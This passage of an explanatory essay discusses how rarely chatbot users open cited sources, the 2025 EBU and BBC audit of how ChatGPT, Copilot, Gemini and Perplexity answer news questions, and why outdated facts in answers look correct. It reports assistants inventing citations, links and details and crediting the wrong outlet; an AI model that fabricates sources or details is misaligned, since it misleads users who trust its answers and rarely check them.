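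The 1% also doesn't measure how often people checked the summary. Some people who clicked probably wanted to read more, while others may have checked the summary through an ordinary result. But even if every click on either kind of link had been a check, people would have checked the summary on the spot in at most about 9% of visits. That is close to how often people looked at citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

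Random citations raised trust in that experiment. If they also do so outside the laboratory, links make answers more believable to many people who never open them, and an answer with an invented citation could seem more reliable than the same answer without one.

Infrequent checking matters more when an answer is private than when it is published. Suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of opening a given source. If only one person sees a chatbot's answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody opens the source. If 200 people read a paper with the same citation, the chance that at least one opens it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Courts and journals therefore expose invented citations that would have gone unnoticed in a chat, even if their readers are no more careful than chatbot users.

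### The broadcasters' audit

News answers can be wrong simply because the news has moved on. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a large audit of such answers. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about news and current affairs in 14 languages. The broadcasting association AIB gives the main results in AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*:

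| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions | 31% |
| Major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

The two narrower categories add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers must have had both a sourcing problem and an accuracy problem.

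The 20% covers outdated information, invented details and other inaccuracies, so it is only an upper limit on the share of answers with a major outdated fact. The 45% can include correct answers that credit the wrong broadcaster, so it isn't the share of false answers either. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists several such sourcing faults, including invented links and crediting the wrong outlet for a story that one news organisation supplied to another.

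Gemini accounts for much of the total. Its answers had significant issues 76% of the time, mainly because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025). If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

These rates probably overstate the problem with current assistants. An earlier BBC study found more errors, although the EBU and BBC warn that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, and companies have since replaced the 2025 models. DW, one of the participating broadcasters, mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis on its page *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. No full repeat appears to have come out in 2026.

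The journalists check news for a living and were looking for faults. People who ask a chatbot about the news usually don't already know the answer. The audit therefore measures how many serious faults reach users, but not how many of them users would notice. Researchers could find out by showing the same answers to ordinary readers, along with some correct ones to measure false alarms.

### Why outdated facts look correct

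Readers can't detect an outdated fact, such as last year's passport fee, from its wording, because the same sentence used to be correct. Checking the citation may not help either. If the chatbot links to a travel article from last year, the article exists, its title and author are correct, and it gives the same fee as the answer. Those three checks would expose an invented or misused source, but only the date could show the reader that the fee is outdated, and many web pages don't display one.

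Without web search, a chatbot relies on text that its developer collected before a certain date, and its information gets older every month. With web search, it first retrieves current pages and then writes an answer based on them. This helps a great deal with facts that change often. For a fact that changes at regular intervals, the chance that a change has occurred since the information was last correct is roughly:

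chance of being outdated = age of the information ÷ time between changes

The formula applies when the information is no older than the time between changes and people ask at random times. Here are some invented examples:

| Fact | Time between changes | Information 12 months old | Information 1 month old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passport fee | 1 year | 100% | 8% |
| The holder of an elected office | 4 years | 25% | 2% |
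| A tax rule | 10 years | 10% | Under 1% |

Search reduces the risk by a factor of 12 in each row, but only if the pages it retrieves are a month old on average. Old pages stay online alongside new ones. After a fee rises, dozens of travel articles may still list the old fee while one official page lists the new one, and a chatbot that relies on the articles will repeat the old fee. It can also combine the two, for example by giving the new fee with last year's processing time.

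A link makes the error easier to find for users who check, because it gives them a place to start. Other users may be less likely to suspect an error, because a chatbot that has just searched the web appears up to date. The most reliable check is still to open the passport office's own page, because an outdated price there would soon cause problems at the counter and someone would have to correct it.
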